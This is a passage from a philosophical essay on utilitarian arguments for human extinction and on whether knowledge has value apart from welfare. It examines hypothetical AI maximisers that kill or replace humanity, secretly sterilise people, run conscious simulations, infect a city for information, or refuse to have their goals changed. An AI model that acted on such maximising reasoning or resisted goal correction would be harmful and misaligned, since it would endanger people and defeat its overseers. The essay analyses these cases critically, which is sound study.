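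Some utilitarians say that people get better results by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating consequences, so a good utilitarian would never become the sort of person who could kill everyone. Knutsson replies that the killing could still be the right act, even if good people wouldn't do it. The best habits also vary from person to person, and a dictator with vast amounts of welfare at stake might do better to calculate. The utilitarians' defence weakens as an agent becomes more powerful, since it depends largely on people making mistakes and needing one another's trust.

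### Rules against killing

The most direct reply is to accept a side constraint, a rule that limits what an agent may do to bring about the best outcome. An agent could aim to reduce suffering or to increase total welfare but never kill anyone to do so. Such a constraint works equally well for both views, although anyone who accepts it is no longer a pure utilitarian.

The rule against killing has to limit the agent's own actions. Vinding's reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering leaves open the option of counting killing as another bad outcome, but that might not restrain a maximiser. If one in a million of Mogensen's 10²⁸ future people died by murder, there would be 10²² murders, so a maximiser could reduce the total number of killings by killing all eight billion people alive today.

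A rule against killing also leaves other ways to end humanity. A negative utilitarian agent could persuade people not to have children, or secretly make them infertile. A total utilitarian agent could let humanity dwindle while happier minds took over its resources. Tännsjö looks forward to a similar future, in which humanity steps aside for wiser successors until every light in the night sky is a blissful robot, though Knutsson doesn't know of any passage in which Tännsjö proposes killing anyone. To protect humanity's future as well as the people now alive, the agent would also need rules about deception, fertility and resources.

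Muehlhauser and Helm warn that rules can conflict or fail to cover a situation. A machine that must never harm a human has no permissible option if every choice, including doing nothing, would harm someone. If its designers instead forbade only killing and allowed it to let people die, it might have to let a disaster kill everyone, even if it could prevent the disaster by killing one person.

In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) argues that negative utilitarians should minimise frustrated needs, including the need for autonomy, instead of suffering alone. When reducing one person's frustration would increase another's, he would postpone the decision until after a fuller ethical analysis. This blocks the quick argument for ending all life, but a powerful agent would face such conflicts in almost everything it did, so most of its choices would depend on that fuller analysis.

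### Better outcomes and right actions

Mogensen argues that the lexical threshold view doesn't by itself recommend extinction, because it only ranks populations. People may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't come from adding up lives.

This reply works for people, but not for a machine whose designers have told it to bring about the highest-ranked outcome. It also has the uncomfortable implication that someone who thinks an empty world would be better might never harm anyone but still have a reason to hope for a catastrophic asteroid strike.

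Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, asks whether someone who could deflect an asteroid that would cause extinction should do it. Using a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, he imagines being offered the chance to live through every painful and pleasant experience that will occur if life continues, and says he would decline. He then imagines a choice between immediate extinction and an hour of torture by electric shock, followed by some period of pleasure and other goods. He thinks it isn't unreasonable to believe that no amount of good could make up for that hour.

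Crisp also suspects that people who aren't in pain underestimate it. Harriet Martineau, who suffered terribly from a tumour, wrote during a remission that she could no longer remember her pains. He concludes only that extinction might be good and that the question deserves far more attention.

Lewis's test may exaggerate the case against life by putting everyone's suffering into one mind. In reality, most people would never experience the worst suffering, although whether that matters is part of the dispute about adding up welfare. A different problem with the asteroid case is that billions of people who want to live would still die early, even though it involves no murder.

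Vinding's case has fewer complications, because everyone freely decides not to have children and humanity dies out peacefully. He doubts that this would be bad and suggests that existence bias may explain why it seems bad. Someone who still finds it tragic must care about more than the rights and wishes of the people now alive, perhaps about future happiness or the survival of humanity itself.

### Thresholds that no life reaches

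Mogensen also points out that a defender of the lexical threshold view could set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever live such a terrible life. If nobody does, extinction would prevent no such lives, and the view would give no reason to want it.

The size of the future makes this hard to rely on. If each person had only a one in 10²⁰ chance of such a life, about a hundred million people in a population of 10²⁸ would still have one. Lowering the threshold further creates another problem, because the view would then allow enough happiness to make up for almost every kind of torture that people have actually endured. Even if the chance of such a life were very small, a maximiser that gave absolute priority to reducing it would have reason to end all sentient life.

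### Stopping at good enough

A satisficer looks for an outcome that is good enough instead of the best possible one. In an online discussion of Knutsson's argument, *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, one commenter calls replacement "ludicrously monomaniacal" and thinks that even fully convinced consequentialists would have wanted to commit in advance not to do it. Knutsson replies that much more needs to be said, and gives the example of a totalitarian leader with the technology to kill and replace nearly everyone.

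A cosmic maximiser would lose very little by leaving humanity alone. Ord estimates that at least 10²¹ stars are within reach, so an agent that left the Sun to us would lose about one part in 10²¹ of what it could achieve. A strict total utilitarian maximiser would take the Sun anyway, because the Sun could power more than a million billion times as many digital minds as there are people today. An agent content with 99.9% of the best possible total would not need to take it.

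But satisficing allows an agent to spare humanity without requiring it to. Killing everyone might also produce a good enough outcome, so the agent would still need a rule against it. Because outcomes are uncertain, an agent that wants to be as sure as possible of reaching its target may also keep gathering resources as a safeguard, and end up behaving much like a maximiser.

Satisficing about suffering is more controversial. Gloor advises people who focus on suffering to accept small traces of it, such as a rock climber's fear of falling, in a future that is otherwise close to utopia. He thinks the fair comparison is with other likely futures, many of which could be far worse. This seems sensible when the suffering is mild and the climber has chosen the risk. It is harder to accept if the good-enough future includes torture, since a limit of one tortured life in a billion would still allow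 10¹⁹ tortured lives among 10²⁸ people.

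## Whether knowledge is good apart from the welfare it brings

The happiest minds that an intelligence maximising welfare could build might know nothing except how good they feel. A hedonist would not count their ignorance as a loss. Others think such a universe would lack something valuable, because nobody in it would understand where they were or how anything worked. If they are right, formulas for comparing futures should include a term for knowledge, and its importance may depend on how far a civilisation spreads.

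Some people who call knowledge good mean only that it is useful. Others mean that it makes the knower's own life go better, even when it brings no happiness. Still others mean that it makes the world better, whether or not anyone benefits.

Suppose an astronomer works out what dark matter is, takes no pleasure in the answer, and dies that night without telling anyone. If knowledge is good only for its uses, her discovery did no good. If knowledge is itself part of a good life, the discovery made her life slightly better. If knowledge makes the world better in its own right, the discovery improved the world for a few hours, and would have done so even if it had made her life worse.

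A total utilitarian who thinks knowledge is part of a good life already counts it as welfare. Someone who thinks knowledge improves the world independently of anyone's welfare has to add a separate term, K, to total welfare. Someone who thinks knowledge is merely useful counts only its effects on welfare.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka writes in *Value Theory* (2014) that gaining valuable knowledge can be good even if someone merely stumbles onto it, without effort or choice. He also describes a view on which people have a separate and stronger duty not to destroy goods such as knowledge. Someone with that view might want to protect all existing knowledge but see no reason to devote a galaxy's resources to finding more.

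### Worlds with equal pleasure

G. E. Moore believed that the right act is the one with the best consequences, but he denied that pleasure is the only thing that makes consequences good. This view is called ideal utilitarianism, or ideal consequentialism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Hastings Rashdall, Franz Brentano and J. M. E. McTaggart held similar views before him.

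In the chapter "Intrinsic Value" of *Ethics* (1912), Moore compares two worlds with exactly the same amount of pleasure. People in the first know many things and appreciate whatever is beautiful or worth loving, while people in the second do neither. A hedonist has no reason to prefer the first world, and would have to prefer the second if it contained even slightly more pleasure. Hedonism also implies that a drunkard's delight in smashing crockery is as valuable as an equally intense enjoyment of *King Lear*. Moore thinks it almost impossible for anyone who understands these implications to accept them, but he admits that he can't prove them false.

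His example takes away love, beauty and moral qualities along with knowledge, so the loss of any of them could explain the verdict. W. D. Ross tests knowledge separately in *The Right and the Good* (1930), where he concludes that virtue, knowledge, pleasure and the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous are all good in themselves. He imagines two universes that match in all of these goods except knowledge, with people in one understanding its nature and laws far better. Ross thinks nobody could doubt that this universe is better.

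Moore finds it plausible that nothing is good unless it contains some pleasure, but he rejects the hedonist inference that everything else in a good life therefore contributes nothing. His reason is that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose a pleasure is worth 10 by itself and a piece of knowledge is worth 0. A person who enjoys understanding something might still have a state of mind worth 15. Knowledge would then add 5 to a life with pleasure in it but nothing to a machine that feels nothing, so a simple sum of welfare and knowledge would overvalue the machine.

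Ross places virtue highest, knowledge next and pleasure lowest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*. But according to a note to the entry, he doesn't rank knowledge above pleasure when knowledge is a mere condition of the intellect. Its higher place seems to depend on the desire for truth that accompanies it, so facts stored by a machine without that desire would presumably not rank above pleasure.

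He also reserves the word "knowledge" for what people grasp with certainty, which excludes most of what anyone could learn about distant galaxies. He gives less value to uncertain true beliefs, partly because he thinks wishes, hopes and fears always help to produce them. Critics reply that careful opinion can be free of these influences, as when someone uses the best polls to give a politician an 84% chance of winning. That seems right, and a mind with accurate probabilities for everything would surely understand the universe better than one that was certain of a few things.

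Ross later came to think that the good is intellectual activity rather than knowledge itself. The difference could matter to a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. A mind that had learned everything would keep the good of knowledge for ever, but it would lose the good of intellectual activity once it had nothing left to work out. The later view also makes it hard to explain why an inquiry that reaches the truth is better than an equally brilliant one that ends in error.

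### Permanent illusions

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine. Its user floats in a tank while the machine stimulates her brain to make her feel that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She doesn't know she is in the tank. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just feel that we are doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people didn't make.

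Some of this reluctance may come from a preference for the life we already have. Someone who learned that she had been in the machine all along, and that her family existed only there, might not want to leave. The example also doesn't isolate knowledge, because the machine takes away real achievements and real friends as well.

Moore described a similar case about seventy years earlier in *The Ideal*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). One person spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and the company of admirable friends, none of which exist. The illusion never ends, so he is never disappointed. Moore thinks this universe is much worse than one in which the scenery and friends are real.

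But a universe with real friends in it also contains their lives, which could explain the difference. Moore therefore considers a universe in which the friends exist but the person only imagines them, without believing they are real. He thinks this is also much worse than one in which the person believes in them, although the friends exist in both. He concludes that true belief adds value of its own. A hedonist can answer that believing in a friend feels different from daydreaming about one, so the person's pleasure differs too.

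Moore comes closer to isolating the value of truth in another case. A lover correctly believes that a worthy person exists, but the qualities he loves are only exactly like that person's, not that person's own. His feelings could be the same as in ordinary love, and the other person exists in both cases, but Moore still finds this one less satisfactory. He gives no further argument to persuade readers who don't share that reaction.

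Moore thinks enjoying something beautiful is best when one rightly believes it is real, less good when one merely imagines it, and worst when one wrongly believes it is real. Bostrom supposes that digital minds could live in simulated surroundings that feel just like ours. On Moore's view, their lives would contain more value if they knew the landscape was simulated than if they mistook it for a physical one. Their affection for each other need not involve any mistake, since the other minds would be as real as their own.

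A designer therefore couldn't tell how much knowledge a mind had just by examining the mind. Two identical brains could hold the same beliefs, but only the one outside the tank would be right. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) discusses the distinction between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it for its internal properties alone. People may value Napoleon's hat for its own sake, but only because Napoleon wore it. Knowledge could likewise be valuable for its own sake because of how a belief relates to the rest of the world.

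These examples support the value of not being wrong about the people and places one loves. They give much less support to the value of accumulating scientific knowledge, because someone could refuse the experience machine without caring what dark matter is. Moore himself writes in *The Ideal* that knowledge has little or no value by itself, though it contributes immensely to love and the enjoyment of beauty. He also thinks most knowledge matters chiefly because it is useful. On his view, a superintelligence that catalogued every star but enjoyed and loved nothing would have achieved almost nothing valuable for its own sake.

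### What a hedonist can reply

Hedonists can accept that people prefer the better-informed world but explain the preference differently. Knowledge is so often useful that we may keep favouring it even when told to ignore its effects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute of this kind about virtue. Ross imagines a world of virtuous people and a world of vicious people that contain equal pleasure. A hedonist objects that virtuous people would make each other happier. Ross answers that the virtuous world might have more disease, which would cancel the difference. The hedonist replies that virtuous people would be more likely to find a cure. This reply applies even better to knowledge, since people who understand biology will usually cure more diseases than people who don't.

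A thought experiment that Baum and Owe use for diversity can also test whether knowledge is good apart from its usefulness. Suppose the universe is about to end, and humanity can send out one capsule whose contents will last forever. Baum and Owe would rather fill it with a cup, a ball and a shoe than with three cups, although nobody will ever use them. Now suppose the capsule can instead hold one of two people, who would be equally content forever. One knows the history of the lost universe, and the other believes that the capsule is all there has ever been. Neither could use the knowledge for anything. Anyone who still prefers to send the person who knows the history has a reason that doesn't depend on usefulness.

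The hedonist may suspect that we imagine the informed person enjoying those memories. The same problem affects Ross's universes. Readers easily picture the pleasure of understanding nature. But if both universes contain equal pleasure, the ignorant one must have more pleasure of some other kind, and Ross doesn't say what it is. Suppose people in one universe spend their evenings reading about cosmology, while people in the other spend theirs dancing and enjoy it just as much. The first universe may still seem better, but this no longer seems beyond doubt.

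Trivial knowledge is a more direct problem for the view that all knowledge is good in itself. A machine that counted the grains of sand on every beach would gain an enormous number of true, exact beliefs. Together they seem worth almost nothing, though on this view each count should add some value.

Ross answers that general principles are more valuable than isolated facts, and that a principle is better the more it explains. Hurka develops a similar idea in *Perfectionism* (1993), where he argues that a good life develops the capacities central to human nature, including theoretical understanding, whether or not the person enjoys it. He thinks understanding is best when a few deep beliefs explain many others, so knowing a law of physics is worth far more than knowing a count of sand grains.

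Hurka's perfectionist theory explains why knowledge would make a person's life go better, but it is harder to apply to designed minds. An engineer could create beings with no capacity for theory. If their nature is to feel bliss, they may already be perfect examples of their kind. A perfectionist who still thinks they lack something has to appeal to more than their nature.

Hedonists can also rank general knowledge above a count of grains of sand, because it is usually more useful and more interesting. The best evidence against them is that many people want general knowledge with no foreseeable use, such as what will happen to the universe after the last star has burned out, and think the answer matters more than the pleasure of reading about it. Examples of trivial knowledge show that truth alone doesn't make a belief worth having, but they don't show that deep understanding is worthless.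 Moore's admission that neither side can prove its case still seems right.

### Knowledge as a cosmic aim

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil says that evolution moves towards greater complexity, knowledge, intelligence, beauty and love. He is often associated with the broader claim that the universe moves towards greater intelligence and knowledge, but he bases this on a prediction that intelligence will spread from Earth until it fills the matter and energy around it, which he calls the universe waking up. Whether this happens depends on intelligent beings, who might instead die out or stay on Earth.

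Even if the forecast came true, it wouldn't show that knowledge is good. The universe is also moving towards greater entropy, and nobody infers from this that entropy is good. Most people already admire the things on Kurzweil's list, but they need a reason other than the trend.

The physicist David Deutsch begins *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) by urging readers to treat the deepest scientific theories as explanations of the world and "not merely as pragmatic foundations" for their fields. This claim about what theories are doesn't imply that explanations are valuable in themselves, since someone can believe that physics describes reality and also think that the description matters only if it helps somebody.

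Deutsch also makes more ambitious claims about creating knowledge. Later in the same book, he argues that nobody can predict the Sun's distant future without taking a view on the future of knowledge, because beings who understood enough might be able to change it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that all evils result from a lack of knowledge and that people can make progress without limit. On these arguments, knowledge is enormously important as a means of removing evils, but a hedonist could accept them all and still leave K out of the formula.

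Whether knowledge can grow without limit is a separate question from whether it is good. In *Theories of Everything*, Barrow (1991) asks whether physicists might one day complete fundamental physics, leaving only the complicated details that follow from its laws. He argues that a complete fundamental theory would still be far from enough to understand the universe. But if the deepest laws are few, a civilisation might find them while it was still on one planet. Settling another billion galaxies could then add mostly facts about particular stars, repeating the problem of the sand grains on a much larger scale. If instead Deutsch is right that explanations never run out, later discoveries could be as deep as earlier ones.

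### How much knowledge adds at scale

In this invented model, the value of knowledge grows slowly as resources increase. Let R be the resources a civilisation controls, and let its welfare W equal R. Let the value of its knowledge K be 1,000 times the base-10 logarithm of R, so that each tenfold increase in resources multiplies welfare by ten but adds only 1,000 to K. Total value is W + K.

This version of K counts each discovery once, however many people know it. K could instead count a discovery once for each person who knows it. Suppose each unit of resources supports one person, everyone knows whatever the civilisation has discovered, and this knowledge is worth log₁₀ R per person. Then K is R × log₁₀ R, which equals the earlier version of K when R is 1,000.

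| Resources (R) | Welfare (W) | K, counted once | Share of total value | K, counted per knower | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 75% | 3,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 29% | 40,000 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 0.6% | 6,000,000 | 86% |

If each discovery counts only once, knowledge's share of a civilisation's total value falls from most of it to almost none as the civilisation grows, because welfare keeps growing. Bostrom allowed that the value of diversity may behave in the same way.

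Suppose the civilisation in this model has to divide R units of resources between welfare and research. If it spends y units on research, total value is R − y + 1,000 × log₁₀ y, which is highest when y is about 434, for any R at least that large. A civilisation with 1,000 units should therefore spend 43% of them on knowledge for its own sake, and one with a million should spend only 0.04%. Either might spend more on research that improved people's lives.

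Counting per knower gives the opposite result, because K grows at least as fast as the population. Anyone who thinks knowledge makes the knower's life go better has to count this way, since each knower benefits. Moore and Ross would probably do the same, because they locate the value in states of mind, and two people who understand a theory have two such states. Counting once makes more sense for someone who values the fact that a civilisation has made a discovery.

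Counting knowledge once for each knower also has an unattractive implication. If digital minds are easy to copy, the most efficient way to increase K may be to fill the universe with copies of one well-informed mind. This would be much like filling it with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, but with understanding in place of pleasure. A maximiser would have no reason to let the copies learn anything new unless discoveries raised K faster than copying did.

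Baum and Owe quote Aquinas's remark that, although an angel is better than a stone, two angels need not be better than an angel and a stone. They cite a 1983 paper by Hurka for the related idea that each additional member of a species might add less value than the one before. Applied to knowledge, this idea suggests a compromise in which the second person to understand a theory adds less value than the first, but more than nothing. Whether welfare eventually far outweighs knowledge then depends on how quickly the value added by each further person falls.

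Baum and Owe also imagine a genie that will rearrange the whole cosmos in whatever way someone thinks is morally best. Maximising welfare might mean repeating one pattern of matter everywhere, leaving very little diversity. One of them would use diversity only to choose between otherwise equally good arrangements, while the other would give up a little of the other values for more diversity. Someone who values knowledge has the same choice, but using knowledge only to break ties would make almost no difference. Understanding takes resources that could have produced more happiness, so exact ties would hardly ever occur.

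### Knowledge and the priority of suffering

Under strict negative utilitarianism, knowledge has no value in itself. If two universes contained the same amount of suffering, neither would be better because its inhabitants understood more. A negative utilitarian could still support much research, such as research into the causes of pain, but only as a way to reduce suffering.

Most suffering-focused views allow other values, and knowledge can be one of them. The Vast future is worth −200,000 to someone who gives suffering 60 times the weight of happiness. Suppose this person also values knowledge, and that the civilisation has a million units of resources. Counting each discovery once adds 6,000, which brings the total to −194,000. Counting each discovery once per knower adds 6,000,000, which brings the total to 5,800,000. Two people who agree about how bad suffering is and how much the civilisation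 would know could therefore disagree about whether it should exist, because only one of them counts a discovery again each time somebody learns it.

A lexical threshold view can keep knowledge from outweighing the worst suffering. Its defenders could say that no amount of understanding makes up for a tortured life, but that understanding still makes one future better than another when neither contains torture.

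## Where the pursuit of knowledge helps or harms welfare

Relieving suffering requires finding out who is suffering and what would help, so anyone who wants less suffering has reason to support a great deal of research. QRI, an institute that studies consciousness, aims both to develop testable theories of joy and suffering and to reduce extreme suffering.

Sotala and Gloor call for research into the biological and algorithmic basis of suffering, partly to learn how likely it is that simple programs can suffer. They cite a report by a US National Research Council committee that supports treating at least all vertebrates as capable of pain, which leaves the question open for insects and software.

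Even human feelings are hard to measure. People in the slums of Calcutta reported more satisfaction with their lives than one might expect. But satisfaction is a judgement about one's life, and Sotala and Gloor point out that suffering may correspond better to negative feelings, which vary separately from satisfaction. In another study they cite, most of the seriously ill hospital patients rated being unable to get out of bed as worse than death, though they were judging a prospect rather than reporting an experience. A utilitarian who misjudged the point where a life is neither good nor bad could count such lives as good when they are bad, or the reverse.

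Moral philosophy also matters for welfare, because the Vast future is excellent if suffering has the same weight as happiness but worse than nothing if it has 60 times the weight. Someone who cared only about welfare would want to think hard about which weight is right before a civilisation did anything irreversible.

### When an answer is no longer worth its cost

If knowledge is only a means, the value of a piece of information is how much learning it before making a decision is expected to improve the outcome. Suppose a civilisation could run a million digital workers, each producing one unit of happiness for other people. If the workers can suffer, each will also suffer 10 units. A study would settle whether they can suffer.

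| Chance that the workers can suffer | Value of the study, suffering weighted equally | Value of the study, suffering weighted 60 times |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| 5% | 450,000 | 950,000 |
| 1 in a million | 9 | 599 |

If the chance that the workers suffer is 20%, neither person would run them without the study, so its value is the happiness the workers will produce if they turn out to be harmless. If the chance is one in a million, both would run them anyway, and the study helps only if it reveals suffering. If the study uses 100 units, the total utilitarian should skip it and the other person should run it.

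With twice as many workers, the study would be worth twice as much but need not cost any more. An answer therefore becomes more valuable as a civilisation grows, but only if it might change what the civilisation does. A discovery valued for its own sake counts once, whatever the civilisation's size, so the welfare of a growing population soon outweighs it.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest cheesecake and can judge a recipe only by trying it. With a billion galaxies available, it might spend a million years and use one galaxy to try every plausible kind. It would then stop searching and make the best one over and over until the end of time.

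A total utilitarian superintelligence that didn't know which experiences were happiest could search in the same way. One galaxy is only a billionth of its resources, so it would probably lose more from the million-year delay. Christiano estimates that delay loses one part in ten billion per year, so a million years would lose one part in 10,000, or less if the superintelligence settled galaxies while it searched. If the search made every later mind 1% happier, the gain would be at least a hundred times the loss from the delay.

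After that, further inquiry would do little to raise welfare. A universe of hedonium might contain no understanding, because unconscious software could maintain it and watch for threats. Suppose each blissful mind has a welfare of 100, and giving it the capacity to understand physics would lower this to 90. A hedonist would leave it ignorant, but someone who thinks its understanding is worth more than 10 would give it that capacity.

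The superintelligence might also stop its research just before an important discovery, since nobody knows in advance what will be discovered. Yudkowsky and Soares think a mind could learn from experience which kinds of apparently pointless inquiry tend to prove useful. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but examine a discoloured patch of ground only when that took little effort. This should make it less likely to stop too early, though past surprises are a poor guide to a discovery unlike any before it. A cautious maximiser could keep researchers at work around a single star for ever. If 10²¹ stars are within reach, this would use almost none of its resources.

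### Minds inside experiments

Research can also cause suffering directly. A superintelligence studying human psychology might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations and destroy them afterwards. Sotala and Gloor take this example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he calls it mind crime.

Bostrom's estimates of computing power show how much suffering one careless project could cause. A computer powered by one star could run about 10²⁵ human minds at once. If roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, for an average of 50 years each, they had five trillion years of experience in total, which the computer could run in about 16 millionths of a second. Simulating their surroundings would take longer, but a researcher could still rerun history a thousand times with small changes using very little of the computer's time.

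Sotala and Gloor also discuss simulations of evolution, which could repeat hundreds of millions of years of hunger and predation. One reason to run them would be to estimate how often intelligent life arises and whether to expect other civilisations. That estimate matters to someone who cares only about suffering because, as in Tomasik's example, whether humane settlement from Earth reduces suffering depends on the chance that aliens would otherwise settle the same region. Running these simulations might be the best way to estimate that chance, but they could create the kind of suffering that settlement was supposed to prevent.

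A utilitarian of any kind could accept such an experiment. If a simulation contained 1,000 units of suffering and had a 10% chance of preventing a million, it would prevent 100,000 in expectation. Under other views, it would be wrong. Sotala and Gloor note that enormous, inescapable suffering could violate a mind's right to meaningful autonomy, and simulated people could not leave the experiment or even learn that they were in one. A hedonist would object to deleting them only because of any happiness they would have had, while someone who cares about fulfilling people's wishes would also object to ending lives that people wanted to continue.

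Less detailed simulations would be safer, but nobody knows how much detail consciousness requires. Ideally, researchers would answer that question before running anything that resembles a mind, but running one may be among the best ways to find out. They could begin with human volunteers, who can describe what they feel and withdraw, and use the results to rule out the riskiest designs. This would be slow, and a superintelligence that didn't care about simulated minds would have no reason to wait.

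### Choosing not to understand suffering

Pearce wants to engineer minds that cannot suffer. In his 2026 manifesto, he tentatively predicts that superintelligences will then choose "invincible super-ignorance" of what suffering was like. A civilisation whose feelings ranged from +70 to +100 would find even the +60s boring, he thinks, and would hardly want to explore anything below zero. He also believes that a deep understanding of suffering would drive anyone insane. He wants to prevent cluster headaches without ever learning what one feels like. He adds that he may be wrong and that ignorance comes in degrees.

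If he is right, either these superintelligences are not complete intelligences or, contrary to his earlier argument, benevolence doesn't require knowing how other beings' pain feels. The headache example supports the second possibility, since Pearce wants to prevent a pain he avoids imagining. But that support is limited because he has felt other pains, while his imagined descendants would have felt none.

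Pearce's claim about insanity is difficult to test. Doctors and nurses who care for the dying see a great deal of suffering, and most stay sane. He could answer that they have not fully understood it, because he says that anyone who understands suffering is deeply disturbed by it, but then no sane witness could count as evidence against him.

The descendants Pearce describes may also have less choice than his prediction implies. In 2012, he wrote that redesign could make unpleasant experience physically impossible by removing the molecular machinery it depends on. A mind without that machinery couldn't choose to experience a headache, but it could still decide whether to keep the records and theories that others had left.

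Discarding them would be dangerous by Pearce's own standards. A faulty genetic edit could bring suffering back, an engineer could build a new kind of mind that feels pain, or explorers could find animals on another planet. Pearce says the problem of suffering is fixable in our forward light-cone, the region of space and time that our actions can affect. To fix it there, our descendants would have to recognise suffering in beings very unlike themselves, perhaps for billions of years.

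People who never feel pain might still be able to recognize suffering. Few doctors working today have seen a case of smallpox, but they could identify one from photographs and laboratory tests because earlier doctors kept good records. Today's doctors, however, know from other diseases what it is like to be ill. Someone whose welfare had never fallen below +70 might read that an animal's was −90 and have no idea why it mattered. Records could show such a person where the suffering was, but they would act only if they already wanted to end it. A strict negative utilitarian should therefore make sure that the desire to end suffering survives, and accept ignorance of how pain feels.

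### A machine that only wants to know

Some proposals make knowledge the goal itself. The clearest example is the mathematical model in Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent that learns to maximise its rewards in any computable world. AIXI needs a teacher to decide what to reward. Orseau replaced the reward with the goal of exploring the world completely, which needs no teacher. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, explains that knowledge is an objective quantity once someone has chosen which hypotheses the agent considers and their starting probabilities.

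The agent begins with a set of hypotheses about its world and changes their probabilities as it observes more. It prefers actions that it expects to teach it the most. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives the formula for one version:

Expected information gain = the sum, over all hypotheses ν, of w(ν) × KL(ν‖ξ)

Here w(ν) is the current probability of hypothesis ν, and ξ is the agent's overall prediction, the average of all the hypotheses' predictions weighted by their probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much ν's predictions differ from that average. If every hypothesis predicts the same thing, the agent can learn nothing from the action and the sum is zero.

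Suppose the agent has four equally likely theories of how a disease spreads, and each predicts a different outcome if the agent infects a city. The correct theory gives the actual outcome a probability of 1, while the average of the four predictions gives it 1/4. The expected information gain is log₂(1 ÷ 1/4), or 2 bits.

| Action | Expected information | Effect on welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Cure a disease by a method that certainly works | 0 bits | +1,000,000 |
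| Run a harmless trial that rules out two of the four theories | 1 bit | 0 |
| Infect the city | 2 bits | −1,000,000 |

If these are its only options and it can take just one, the agent infects the city. It would choose the harmless trial if that taught it more, so it isn't acting out of cruelty. The formula doesn't include the last column. The agent would also value a count of sand grains as much as a law of physics if each removed the same amount of uncertainty, so the measure doesn't match what Ross and Hurka admired in knowledge.

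The design does avoid the familiar failure of an agent faking its own rewards. Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent that could tamper with their own inputs. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explains that an agent can fake its rewards by controlling what it perceives, but cannot fake knowledge, because it would already know about any surprise it planted for itself.

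His first version had a different weakness. It worked only in worlds without randomness and could mistake noise for information, so it might watch an untuned television for ever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) corrected this. Its agent ignores noise, because once it knows a signal is random, it has nothing more to learn from it. It also avoids traps it could never escape. It would therefore learn little from an empty universe, but it might learn as much from a world full of disease and conflict as from a happy one.

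Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023 with the stated goal of understanding the true nature of the universe. He argued that an AI with this aim would want to preserve humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. But such an AI could find harmful things interesting too, such as epidemics, and it might eventually learn all it wanted to know about us. It could also keep people alive to study them and still treat them badly. Moreover, a company's mission statement doesn't determine what goals its systems acquire in training.

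### Whether intelligence brings curiosity

Musk's hope depends on somebody building a curious machine. Others expect any superintelligence to value discovery, since it could hardly become so capable without investigating the world. Yudkowsky and Soares think this confuses investigation with the feeling that motivates humans to investigate. People enjoy finding things out and approve of that enjoyment, but a machine could instead decide what to investigate by calculating which information was likely to be useful.

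They add that human curiosity isn't especially efficient. Students can enjoy a story about Thor throwing thunderbolts more than the mathematics of lightning, although the mathematics is far more useful. The pleasure of discovery also wouldn't persuade a machine to become curious. A machine that already investigated whatever was useful might see a love of discovery much as you would see a drug that made you love opening car doors. You open car doors to get in and out of cars, and the drug wouldn't help you buy groceries. It might even leave you opening and closing the door all day.

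This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence guarantees a love of knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI that began with a drive towards curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation. That seems right if the AI wants knowledge only as a means. But if it wants knowledge for its own sake, their argument about goals implies that it would keep the drive. They say a machine devoted to making titanium cubes would refuse to become one devoted to happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. A machine devoted to discovery would have the same reason to refuse a change that led to fewer discoveries.

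They also accept that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake. Natural selection favoured curiosity because it was useful, yet people are also curious about things of no practical use to them, such as dead stars. Training might have a similar effect on models. They think models will most likely use these strategies purely out of calculation, but they give no probability.

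Discovery usually brings humans some happiness, but a designer could build researchers that feel nothing, or ones that enjoy discovery as much as people do or more. If both kinds did the work equally well, a total utilitarian would prefer the ones that enjoy it. But a total utilitarian would choose minds that felt blissful without discovering anything over either kind of researcher if those minds produced more happiness from the same energy.

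### Three imperatives without weights

Shapiro, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities*, propose giving an AI agent all three aims. Their design has six layers, and the top one holds a constitution written in ordinary language. It includes instructions to reduce suffering and increase prosperity and understanding throughout the universe. They call these instructions heuristic imperatives, meaning rules of thumb that also give the agent a purpose. They avoid the words "minimise" and "maximise" to acknowledge trade-offs, and they don't rank the three aims.

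This wording avoids some of the worst results of maximising a single quantity. An agent told to reduce suffering, rather than eliminate it, need not end all life, but the wording doesn't rule that out. A comment on the online post *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment* describes a prosperous, all-knowing AI in a world with no people and therefore no suffering. Whether this satisfies the imperatives depends on whose prosperity counts. GATO Framework's *Heuristic Imperatives* defines prosperity as the well-being, flourishing and economic growth of all life forms, which would exclude the empty world if the loss of human prosperity counted against it. If only the total mattered and the AI counted as a life form, its own prosperity could make up for ours. A participant in the forum discussion *What is a heuristic imperative?* objects that "suffering" and "prosperity" are so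 vague that politicians could endorse both aims and do nothing.

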